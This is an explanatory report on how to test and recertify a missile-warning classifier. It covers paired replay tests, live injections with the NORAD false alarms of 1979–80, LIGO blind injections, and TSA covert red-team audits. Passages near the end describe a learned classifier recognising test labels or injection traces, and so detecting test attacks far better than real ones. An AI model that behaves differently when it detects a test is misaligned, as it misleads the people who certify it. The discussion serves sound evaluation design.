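Recertification often starts from a classifier that officials have already approved, and regulators in other fields face the same situation. In the United States, a company can get simplified approval for a medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave the railway at least as safe as before.

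Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, calculate how much such a comparison can support. Suppose that the old version's miss probability is known to be *p*ₒ and that an engineer has confidence *w* that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the new version's expected miss probability is

*w* × *p*ₒ + (1 − *w*).

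This has the same form as the coverage formula and is just as strict. If the old version misses 0.1 percent of attacks and the engineer is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, the worst-case expected miss rate is 10.1 percent, because the remaining 10 percent of doubt must allow for the possibility that the new version misses every attack.

A few tests on the new version remove most of this pessimism. In one of their examples, the engineer is only 99 percent sure that the old version misses at most 0.1 percent, and 90 percent sure that the new version is no worse.

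| Tests of the new version without a miss | Worst-case expected miss probability |
|---|---|
| **0** | 11.1% |
| **10** | 0.51% |
| **1,000** | 0.104% |
| **10,000** | 0.100% |

Ten tests make a large difference because a version that missed most attacks would almost certainly miss at least one of the ten. After 1,000 tests, further testing hardly helps. The engineer has claimed only that the old version misses at most 0.1 percent of attacks, so the worst case allows the new version to miss 0.1 percent too, however many tests it passes.

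A common shortcut is to use the probability distribution for the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this can be too optimistic even when the engineer is certain that the new version is better. Failure-free tests quickly rule out a terrible version, but if the old version was terrible, the new one may be mediocre, which is harder to rule out. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure probability after 10,000 failure-free tests is about two-thirds higher than the shortcut gives.

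The confidence *w* also needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, because changing one line can affect any input. They add that the risk of a new alarm system would be relatively easy to assess only if it behaved almost exactly like the old one. A retrained classifier may differ from its predecessor in thousands of small ways that nobody intended.

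### Replaying a frozen library

Engineers can measure some of those differences directly by running the old and new versions on the same library of scenarios, with identical attacks and random noise. They should also set both versions' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise the new version could miss fewer attacks only because it reports attacks more readily.

Suppose the library has 1,000 attacks, of which the old version misses 12 and the new one misses 10. The totals alone show a small improvement. Comparing the two versions attack by attack also shows whether the new one misses any attacks that the old one caught.

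| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects** | 980 | 8 |
| **Old version misses** | 10 | 2 |

The new version has fixed ten misses and introduced eight. The total would also have fallen from 12 to 10 if it had fixed two and introduced none, so the totals alone don't reveal the new misses. If all eight involved missiles launched from submarines close to the coast, the update would have made the classifier worse at recognising that kind of attack, which may leave the least time to respond.

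An exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, asks whether the difference between the versions could be due to chance. It ignores the 982 scenarios on which they agree. If neither version is better, each of the 18 disagreements is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to eight is

*p* = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 18 tosses) ≈ 0.81.

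The totals therefore provide no evidence that either version is better. Engineers can still replay each of the eight new misses, find out why it happened and decide whether the cause matters. The statistical test gives every scenario equal weight, regardless of how likely the attack is.

Rejecting any update with a new miss could be reasonable for a small edit to a rule-based program, but it might block nearly every improvement to a learned classifier, which may change its answers on borderline cases whenever developers retrain it, even on the same data. Developers could retrain the old version several times and count how many misses appear and disappear by chance. Eight new misses would be less worrying if retraining alone usually produced seven and the eight had nothing in common.

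### Why "not significantly worse" is not "as good"

A *p* value of 0.81 doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. The new version's miss probability is 0.2 percentage points lower in the library, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.0 points lower to 0.6 points higher. The old version missed 1.2 percent, so the new version's miss probability could be about 50 percent higher than the old one's and still be consistent with the results.

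Small tests make this problem worse. Suppose that a library has 40 attacks, and that an update fixes no misses and introduces four new ones. The classifier now misses a tenth of the library that it used to detect, but the paired test gives *p* = 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The test can never reach significance when the old and new versions give different results on fewer than six attacks, so a developer who wanted an update to pass could test it on fewer attacks.

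A fair test of "as good" reverses the burden of proof. Officials first decide how much worse the new version may be, for example 0.2 percentage points, and approve it only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below that margin. With 1,000 scenarios, the update above fails because the interval reaches 0.6 percentage points. If the versions still disagreed on 1.8 percent of scenarios but had equal totals, the update would need about 17,000 independent scenarios to pass.

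Comparing scores takes fewer scenarios. If the new version scores the same attacks 0.1 lower on average than the old one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1,000 independent scenarios are more than enough to detect the drop, even if neither version misses an attack. For learned classifiers, engineers first have to put the scores on a common scale, for example by measuring how far each score is above its own version's threshold.

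### How a library loses value

A library gives its most reliable estimate the first time engineers use it. Developers then study the misses and fix them, as they should. If the next version detects all 1,000 attacks, engineers can't tell from that result whether the developers removed a general weakness or tuned the program to those particular attacks.

The estimate can also become too favourable even if nobody studies the misses. Suppose developers try 20 versions, each with a true miss probability of 1 percent and independent errors. In a library of 1,000 attacks, a typical version misses ten, but the best of the 20 will probably miss about five. If the developers submit that version and report its score, the miss probability they claim will be about half the true one.

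The zero-failure limit has the same weakness. A classifier that misses 1 percent of attacks has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests. If developers submit 14 such versions, each to a fresh set of 300 tests, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. Officials who see only the successful attempt will think they have 95 percent confidence that the classifier misses less than 1 percent of attacks, so they need a record of every attempt.

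Engineers can still use an old library to check that known faults have not returned. To estimate the miss probability, they need a separate library that the developers have never seen, controlled by someone outside the development team. Each time the team receives detailed results from the separate library, its custodian should move the scenarios they cover to the old library and replace them with new ones.

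A frozen library also becomes less representative as other countries build new missiles. If its coverage falls from 95 to 90 percent, the cautious limit doubles from about 5 to about 10 percent, even though the classifier and its test results haven't changed. New scenarios can restore coverage only if they include the new missiles. Computers can generate thousands of new runs from the old threat models overnight, but analysts may need years to produce a usable eleventh model.

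## Can test attacks be fed into the live warning system?

Replaying a library of attacks on a laboratory computer tests the warning software but little else. In a real attack, the data also have to travel from a satellite or radar across several communication links and appear on the right screens, and a crew has to believe them. Suppose an update makes one computer send slightly longer launch reports, and the older computer that receives them cuts off the last digits. Both computers could pass their own tests, but sending an artificial attack through the whole chain would reveal the fault.

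In this kind of test, called an injection, engineers feed artificial events into real data or a running system and see whether the system detects them. Apart from a real launch, only an injection into the live system exercises the real links, software and crews together. It is also dangerous, because it is realistic only if people and computers respond to the artificial data as they would to an attack.

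### Entry points and advance notice

Engineers can inject an attack at several points, and the test covers only the parts of the chain after that point.

| Entry point | What engineers insert | What the test skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor** | An imitation echo or heat source | Very little |
| **Data link** | Artificial raw sensor data | The sensor |
| **Processor** | Artificial tracks or launch reports | The sensor and its links |
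| **Display** | A finished picture of an attack | Everything except the crew and its procedures |

The detection probability of the whole chain is a product:

*d* = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ × *d*₄.

The four factors are the chances that the sensor, the link, the processor and the crew each pass on an attack signal that reaches them. If they are 0.90, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the chain reports 85 percent of attacks. Engineers who inject test attacks at the processor would measure only the last two factors, which multiply to 95 percent. If an update to the sensor's software then halved the first factor, the chain would report 42 percent of attacks, but the injection test would still give 95 percent.

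Injecting a test attack at the sensor avoids this problem but is often impractical. Engineers can feed an artificial echo into a radar's receiver, but they can't easily place an artificial rocket plume in front of a satellite. A planned missile launch is the nearest equivalent.

Tests also differ in whether the crew knows when the artificial data will arrive. An announced test can show that the equipment carries the signal, but it is a weak test of the crew, because nobody on shift has to decide whether the attack is real. A blind test, which only a few organisers know about, measures that decision but removes the main protection against someone acting on a false attack.

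### The false raid of 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was still developing its new 427M computer system and had no isolated computer for testing it. Its officials had requested one, but the request was refused for "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive. On 9 November, NORAD was testing the 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated attack appeared on NORAD's regular warning display and on screens at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile command of the time.

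Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what followed in a memo to President Carter, which survives in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within 60 seconds, officers at the other two command posts had noticed contradictions, because they also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. Officers in a threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was spurious. By then, the National Security Archive reports, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

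Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander never established the cause. After a four-month investigation, he told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not replicate the "precise mode of failure" of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980).

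Accounts also differ on how far the alarm went. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, Smith's article from the 21st Space Wing's press office, says that command centres notified the President and that the incident nearly started a world war. Declassified records from the time, which are better evidence than a retelling decades later, do not support this. The call reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who learned that the alarm was false before he telephoned Carter. Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated.

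Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data twice in two days.

### Two tests in March 1980

*NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) contains two memos of 7 March 1980 that document both events. On 5 March, engineers were verifying a new PAVE PAWS radar, a type that watches for submarine-launched missiles, before it entered service. Two simulations went well. Soon after a third simulation tape started, the computer treated one simulated target as real, and within about a minute NORAD had convened a missile display conference. Staff had followed every procedure, and a general was monitoring the test. The fault was in software that should have kept simulated and real targets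 apart.

On 6 March, NORAD ran a test with the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and part of the satellite network. The organisers notified the participants 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD to show that a test was running, and opened a telephone conference with all the participants. Two hours into the test, someone at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. NORAD convened a display conference four minutes later, although the participants already knew what had happened.

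The two memos give different accounts of who made the mistake. According to the military staff's draft, the operator in Australia set the switch wrongly. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that an operator at Buckley had sent Australia the wrong order. Perry's version is probably better, since a cover note called the staff draft "poorly written" and recommended shelving it. The difference affects the remedy, because a guard over the switch might stop a slip of the hand but would not stop an operator from correctly carrying out a wrong order.

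No military forces reacted on either day. The 72 hours' notice made the 6 March leak almost harmless, but it also meant that the test could not show how the same officers would judge an unexpected attack.

### The line checks of June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 began with a routine test in which NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Hart and Goldwater explain that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

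At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a faulty integrated circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. NORAD's staff said by telephone that they had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens later showed an attack too, with different numbers.

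Officers rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off as a precaution, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

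To find the fault behind the first alarm, NORAD ran the live system again in the same configuration while it was still connected to the nuclear forces. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June and set off a second alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater report that engineers traced the fault to one chip in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages. But according to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again. An intermittent fault would explain both findings, but it would make any repair hard to verify.

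### What NORAD changed, and what the changes cost

NORAD added software to trace each message and confirm that what went out matched what came in. Staff also got a display of the outgoing messages, which they previously could not see. The new format for line checks reported only the state of the communication system. GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning message.

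The new line check was much safer, because a stray digit could no longer turn it into an attack warning. But the old one had continuously tested the message that NORAD would send in a war. If a fault now corrupted the field for the number of missiles, the routine checks would not reveal it. To find the fault before an attack, NORAD would have to send a full warning message as a test.

The largest remedy was a $16 million offsite test facility in Colorado Springs, physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain. Officials approved it in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18 months, and it began limited operation on 29 September 1980. GAO called it a "functional equivalent" of the live 427M system. Engineers could use it to overload new software with a simulated mass raid without any risk of the raid appearing on a live display.

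A functional equivalent still differs from the original. After the June alarms, technicians audited more than 3,000 wires in the live system and, as Hart and Goldwater report, corrected errors in both the wiring and its documentation. A copy built from that documentation would not have contained the same mistakes or the faulty chip. Offsite testing is good for finding errors in software, which is identical in both places, but poor for finding a fault in one particular machine.

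NORAD also put tests under central control. Smith describes an 18-person unit, the Test Control Flight, that separates test data from real data for about 150 tests and exercises a year. At least six of its members oversee each one, and they hold a telephone conference with all participants. Under the 21st Space Wing rulebook, a radar site in 2017 had to cancel a test if the organisers had not contacted its test manager at least an hour before the start. The site also had to ask for permission 30 minutes before each scheduled activity and again five minutes before.

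Smith writes that no test or exercise under the flight's control has caused an incident since the unit began in 1980. If the unit oversaw 150 tests a year for 30 years, 4,500 tests without an incident would put the chance of one at no more than about one in 1,500 per test. That is a good record, although the claim comes from the unit itself. It presumably covers tests with careful notice, so it provides little evidence about the risk of a blind test.

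### Running a copy in parallel

Engineers can avoid much of the danger by running the new version as a parallel copy that receives live sensor data but cannot send warnings. The old version continues to issue warnings, and engineers compare the outputs of the two. This exposes the new version to real sunlight, satellites, launches and communication delays.

Parallel running is better for finding differences between the two versions than for proving a low error rate. If the new version runs for three months without a false alarm, the 3/*T* rule still gives an upper bound of about 12 false alarms a year. Comparing the versions' scores on every test launch and glint of sunlight would reveal much more about how they differ. But unless an attack occurs during those three months, neither version is tested on one.

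Engineers can add that chance by injecting attacks into the parallel copy. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar method for the centres that watch computer networks for intruders. A program builds artificial cyberattacks and feeds them either into the live network traffic or into a separate "shadow network", which can replay recorded traffic as background. The researchers tested it with 124 students, two kinds of attack, and two configurations of a real centre's system, one better than the other. The method detected the difference between the configurations and reported no differences where none were expected. The experiment shows that injected attacks can be used to compare two configurations, but it doesn't show how professionals would perform against an attack that was not designed for a test.

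Because the live version aims the radar, a parallel copy, like a recording, lacks the echoes of any extra radar pulses that the new software would have sent. A separate crew can watch the copy's displays, but they know that nothing they do will reach a bomber base.

The separation also has to be physical. According to Smith, testers in November 1979 had intended to use an offline backup system. Engineers can use a one-way link that carries live data to the copy and lets nothing return. A rule against connecting the two systems is weaker, as the switch in Australia showed.

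### LIGO's blind injections

The LIGO observatories in the United States look for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding stars. Until 2015 LIGO, like an attack-warning classifier, had never recorded the kind of event it was built to detect. Its scientists could test it safely because a false detection would at worst have embarrassed them.

A gravitational wave slightly changes the lengths of a detector's two long arms. LIGO's staff can imitate a wave by moving the detector's mirrors, a technique they call hardware injection. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) describes injections that physically changed the arm lengths of three detectors, including Virgo in Italy. Tau and Whelan (2025) point out in *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data* that such a signal enters before anyone cleans or prepares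 the data. A hardware injection therefore tests steps that scientists skip when they add a signal to recorded data.

On 16 September 2010, a few insiders injected an artificial signal into gravitational-wave detectors without telling the analysts. It imitated a black hole merging with a neutron star, the very dense core left by an exploded star. The search software flagged the signal within minutes. The analysts calculated that noise would produce a signal that strong only about once in 7,000 years, and they wrote a paper announcing a discovery. The organisers revealed the injection in March 2011. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reported no real detection.

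The exercise tested everything from the mirrors to the scientists' willingness to believe their own result, but it was a very weak measurement of detection probability. By the formula for tests without a miss, one success only puts an upper bound of 95 percent on the miss probability.

An earlier blind injection was less successful but perhaps more useful. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes a signal that organisers injected while the ground was shaking at one of the observatories. A filter for poor-quality data rejected that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. The analysts found it among the rejected data only after the organisers had revealed the answer, so the test didn't show whether the team would have followed it up unprompted. In the invented warning system, the filter that discarded images with more than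 50 hot spots failed in a similar way.

Knowing a test signal's settings can also make a detector look better than it is. Tau and Whelan searched for two artificial signals that imitated a spinning neutron star. They confirmed the second only with a deeper search at the exact settings the injection team had used. A search that deep across all plausible settings would have taken too much computing power, so a realistic search could not have confirmed the signal.

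Hardware injections can also reveal how noise weakens a signal. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) describes an injection that measured 27 percent weaker than expected at one observatory and 19 percent weaker at the other, because a burst of noise followed it. The study injected copies of the first real signal, which LIGO had recorded in September 2015. Since then, LIGO's scientists have been able to compare their artificial signals with real ones, which missile-warning engineers cannot do without a nuclear attack.

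### An injection that nobody wrote down

Injections can mislead people long after a test has ended. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, searched LIGO's old data with modern software and found what looked like a collision of two neutron stars on 5 June 2007. By their estimate, noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in a billion years. They had already removed every injection on the public list and checked LIGO's internal records for others. A matching signal then turned up in the channel that moves one of the mirrors. It was an injection from 2007 that was missing from the list.

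The software correctly detected a signal in the data. Its very low false-alarm rate estimated how often noise would imitate a collision and did not account for the chance that a person would imitate one.

A missing label could do more harm in a warning system that is trained on its own archive. Suppose a site runs artificial raids and fails to mark some of them as artificial. Because no attack took place on those days, developers label the data "no attack" and use them to train the next version, which would learn to classify a mass raid as harmless. The new version would raise fewer false alarms during exercises, which might look like an improvement, but it would also be more likely to miss a real raid.

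### Threat images in airport X-ray screening

Airports inject artificial threats on a much larger scale. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, but real bombs are extremely rare. A threat image projection system adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was artificial. Many countries require such systems. Airports use them to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

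Airports can measure detection this way because they know which images contain an artificial weapon and can collect many results. If a screener finds 850 of 1,000 projected weapons, the detection rate is 85 percent, give or take about two points. This rate applies to the screener and the library of weapons, not to the X-ray machine, because the artificial image is added at the display. Airports seldom publish their rates.

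Some projected images look wrong because the computer may place a weapon where it could not fit or leave visible traces of editing. Screeners who rated a representative sample for Riz à Porta and colleagues judged that 24 percent of the images had such artefacts. If a screener detected every weapon with an artefact but only 80 percent of the others, the measured rate would be 85 percent (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.80), five points above the rate for realistic images.

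Projected weapons also make threats seem more common than they are, which changes how people search. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered, X-ray-like images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Airports may benefit if artificial weapons keep screeners alert for real ones. But a detection rate measured with frequent artificial threats would overstate how well a crew that rarely sees threats would detect them.

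Frequent blind tests could make missile warning less reliable. Suppose that a crew sees 26 artificial attacks a year, real attacks come once in 1,000 years, and the crew cannot tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, an apparent attack would then have at most about one chance in 26,000 of being real, and crews would reasonably assume that every alarm was another test. A screener who treats every weapon as real causes a short delay, but a warning officer who treats every attack as real may set bombers in motion.

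When LIGO's first real signal arrived in 2015, its scientists had to establish that nobody had injected it as a test. They could take as long as they needed, but a missile launched from a submarine might land before officers could rule out a test.

### Signs that give a test away

A test attack injected into the live system needs a label so that other computers don't act on it. If a learned classifier can read the label, it may learn to recognise the label instead of the attack. Suppose real attacks score N(4,1) against a threshold of 5, as they do for classifier B, and a test label adds three points to the score. The classifier would detect 98 percent of test attacks but only 16 percent of real ones.

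Engineers can remove the test label before the data reach the classifier and restore it afterwards. Hiding the label makes the test more valid but less safe, because if the label is not restored, the system will report the simulated attack as real. Something similar happened on 5 March 1980, when a radar's computer lost track of which target was simulated.

A learned program might still recognize a test after its explicit label is deleted. Under the 21st Space Wing rulebook, the 10th Space Warning Squadron may run a "Mass Raid tape" every other Wednesday to verify its system. A learned program with access to the date could associate raids with Wednesdays, and a crew certainly could. Artificial data may also have unusually regular timing or too little noise. Engineers can check for such clues by training a second program to tell artificial attacks from recorded surrogate events, such as test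 launches. If it succeeds, they must determine whether it relies on a real difference between the missiles or on a trace of the injection.

In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected the false raids quickly, mainly because the displays showed an attack while the satellites and radars showed nothing. The artificial data had entered late in the chain, so it didn't affect the sensors. A more realistic test would put matching signals into every sensor, as an attack would. This would test dual phenomenology properly, but if the test escaped control, officers could not detect the error by comparing the sensors with the displays.

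### Is a blind test worth the risk?

Organisers would need 29 blind tests without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the live chain misses fewer than 10 percent of attacks. If each test had one chance in 1,500 of escaping control, the chance of at least one escaping would be about 2 percent. But that figure assumes blind tests are as safe as announced ones. If each test's chance of escaping were one in 100 because nobody on shift had been told, the risk over the series would be 25 percent.

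An escaped test would probably not start a war. Test data, line checks and fault-finding caused five alarms between November 1979 and June 1980, and people contained all of them. However, those alarms came in peacetime and contained obvious contradictions. Other countries may also react to aircraft and command posts taking off. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

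Engineers would also learn rather little from the 29 tests. They can estimate the software's detection probability by running thousands of test attacks on an isolated copy, with almost no risk. They need the live system mainly to find broken connections and incompatible equipment, and a few announced tests should expose any fault that would make the system miss every attack.

The crew's judgement under surprise still has to be tested. Organisers could do this at one site if they physically disconnected its outgoing lines and had officers who knew about the test at every command post that normally receives its reports. Another site would have to take over its duties during the test. This would keep the surprise but leave the links between sites untested. A fully blind test that reached the people who advise a president on nuclear weapons seems very hard to justify. Organisers would also have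 to cancel it during a crisis, so it could never measure how crews judge an alarm when an attack is most likely.

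## What does a red team add?

A blind injection shows how a crew responds to an attack the organisers scripted. A red team plays the adversary and looks for the attack that the system handles worst. It can work on an isolated copy of the warning software, which avoids the dangers of a live test.

### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose an adversary could launch 1,000 kinds of attack, all equally likely. A classifier always detects 990 of them and always misses the other ten, so its miss probability is 1 percent. Engineers who draw 70 attacks at random have about an even chance of seeing no misses. A red team that finds one of the ten and repeats it 70 times will record 70 misses.

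Both results are correct. The classifier would miss an adversary who chose at random 1 percent of the time, and one who knew what the red team knows every time. If *k* is the chance that the adversary finds the weakness and uses it, and the adversary otherwise chooses at random, then

P(miss) = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.01.

With *k* at 30 percent, the miss probability is about 31 percent. A red team's notes provide some information about *k*, which random tests don't. An adversary is more likely to think of a weakness that two people found in a week from public documents than one that took a year and a copy of the source code to find.

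A red team for a warning classifier should also look for the opposite failure, a harmless event that the classifier reports as an attack. Someone might try to provoke a false warning, or a natural event can cause one. The team can start from recorded events that scored close to the threshold and vary them in simulation.

The same team should look for both missed attacks and false alarms, because fixing one can increase the other. If the team finds an attack that scores 4.5 on classifier A, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.5 would catch it but raise false alarms from 0.15 to about 1.8 a year.

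### What success and failure prove

A single successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists if other people can reproduce the attack and it doesn't depend on a fault in the test set-up. Engineers can repair the weakness without first proving that an adversary would have thought of it.

A red team's success rate does not estimate the probability that the classifier would miss an attack in a war. The team picks cases that seem likely to fool the classifier, drops methods that fail and may repeat one that succeeds. It may have had access to the software's design documents, which an adversary might lack, or it may have had only three weeks to work, while an adversary might have ten years. Changing the team's time or access would change the success rate even if the classifier stayed the same.

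A team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence, and how weak depends on its skill and effort. Let *w* be the probability, before the exercise, that the classifier has a serious weakness, and *f* the chance that the team would find it. After an unsuccessful search,

P(weakness | none found) = *w*(1 − *f*) / [*w*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *w*)].

Suppose the probability of a weakness, *w*, is 50 percent before the search. If the team has a 90 percent chance, *f*, of finding a weakness that exists, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability to 9 percent. If *f* is 20 percent, the probability falls only to 44 percent. Engineers can roughly estimate *f* by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the software and counting how many the team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

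### Covert tests at US airports

Airport checkpoints, like warning classifiers, look for attacks that almost never happen. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security audits them by sending people through with simulated weapons and explosives. Roth counted eight such audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004 (*Frustrated Travelers*, 2016).

The public version of the best-known audit, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), is a one-page summary. According to the summary, the auditors examined screeners, body scanners and the software that marks suspicious areas on a passenger's outline, and made one recommendation. The department withheld the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results.

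A week later John Roth, then the inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports (*Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth, 2015). He said that technology, procedures and people had all failed.

The famous figure, that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, came from a leak that Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015). Government officials confirmed the results to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). Both outlets wrote of dozens of airports, which conflicts with Roth's sworn count of eight. Roth's count is probably right, but the mismatch is a reason for some caution about the leak's other details.

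If the figure is accurate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 88 to 99 percent. That interval applies to further tests of the same kind by similar testers. A terrorist would not necessarily have had a 95 percent chance of getting through, because the 70 tests were not a random sample of the attacks that terrorists would attempt.

A red team's success is more worrying when its testers are less skilled. Fishel and colleagues recall that in 2013 the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, described the agency's red team as "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly. That was a fair point, because experts with inside knowledge may succeed where real attackers would not. But Roth testified that the 2015 testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". If ordinary auditors could find the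 weaknesses, *k* was probably high.

Later audits kept finding problems. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) identified vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. In *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), DHS OIG told Congress that covert testing still revealed "persistent and troubling problems". DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported the same three kinds of vulnerability in checked-bag screening. The 2017 and 2022 reports withheld the detailed results.

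CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent classified audit. Investigators questioned whether the screening technology was ready for a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. If it wasn't, the change in procedure had opened a security gap even though the machines were the same. Kristi Noem, the former homeland security secretary, had testified that all the audit's recommendations were in place, but CBS News reports that a memo from the inspector general undercut her claim.

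These repeated findings do not show that screening stayed equally poor, because a competent red team moves on to the next weakness after a repair and may keep reporting vulnerabilities even as screening improves. To measure a trend, auditors would have to repeat the same tests and compare the rates. According to Roth, they made one such comparison in 2014 and found that checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009 despite an investment of over $550 million.

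### The same test with different testers

The TSA also runs its own covert tests, and they show how much a result can depend on who runs the test. In 2015 a contractor repeated tests that local airport staff had been running, and screeners did worse on the contractor's version. The TSA concluded that the local tests had probably overstated performance, partly because staff had trouble keeping them secret.

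The TSA then set up two sets of testers, one local and one from headquarters, to run the same scenarios. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 of these tests. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams measured lower detection rates than the local teams in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit each time. The rates are classified. For checked bags, where screeners don't meet the tester, the two sets of results agreed closely enough to satisfy the TSA.

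Airport screeners passed every local test that GAO's auditors watched but failed numerous headquarters tests. GAO saw likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the organisers used the same bag every time. A learned classifier that recognises artificial data by some trace of the injection would produce the same misleadingly good results.

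Another TSA office, Inspection, combines a red team's choice of attack with random sampling. Its specialists design a scenario from current intelligence, and its statisticians choose the airports at random. It once ran 280 tests of a single scenario at larger airports. If screeners had detected the simulated attack in half of the tests, the margin of error would have been about six percentage points. The resulting miss rate does estimate the probability of a miss, but only for that kind of attack at those airports. Engineers could test a warning classifier the same way by taking a weakness a red team has found and randomly varying the weather, location and sensor noise.

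Finding a weakness does not ensure that anyone will repair it. Inspection referred nine vulnerabilities to a new TSA process for fixing them, but none had been formally resolved by September 2018. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. The TSA later added deadlines, according to GAO. Testers also struggled to explain the failures. They had to attribute each one to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or too little importance placed on a procedure, and those the auditors interviewed chose one cause by default after ruling out the other two. A review board needs to know what caused a miss as much as what caused a false alarm, because a dim signal, a bad rule or a lost message could each produce the same miss.

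### Cyber assessments of warning radars

A cyber red team attacks the computers around the classifier. An intruder who can change the data, the threshold or the outgoing report could hide a nuclear attack or fake one, however well the classifier works.

DOT&E lists three cyber assessments of missile-defence radars in fiscal year 2025. In a cooperative assessment, testers work openly with the system's staff to find weaknesses. In an adversarial assessment, a team acts like an attacker to see whether the system can still do its job.

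| Date | System | Cooperative | Adversarial | DOT&E observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | Long-range radar in Alaska and the missile-defence command network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **July 2025** | AN/TPY-2 transportable radar | Yes | Yes | No |
| **July 2025** | Early-warning radar at Fylingdales, England | Yes | Not listed | No |

The Fylingdales radar is the closest case to strategic warning. The Space Force's training and readiness command assessed it against "insider" and "nearsider" threats, under a test plan that DOT&E had approved. An insider has authorised access to the system, and a nearsider is normally someone who can get physically close to the equipment but has no account on it. The listing does not mention a remote attacker.

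The public report shows that the three assessments took place but gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found a serious weakness or even tried to alter a warning. DOT&E is more open about the whole missile-defence system, which has "an extensive cyber-attack surface" that nobody has rigorously tested under realistic conditions. It attributes the lack of testing partly to delays in other tests and partly to equipment that was unavailable or that the Missile Defense Agency later judged untestable as configured. Assessing radars one at a time could miss an attack that passes through several systems.

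### Can a red team think like the adversary?

A red team can try only what its members think of, and they usually come from the same country, read the same intelligence and trained in the same institutions as the people who built the system. An adversary may also deliberately look for what the defenders have overlooked. Roth told the Senate that 17 of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 were unknown to US intelligence, and that their organisation had recruited many of them because they were unknown. His example concerns people, but the same reasoning applies to methods of attack.

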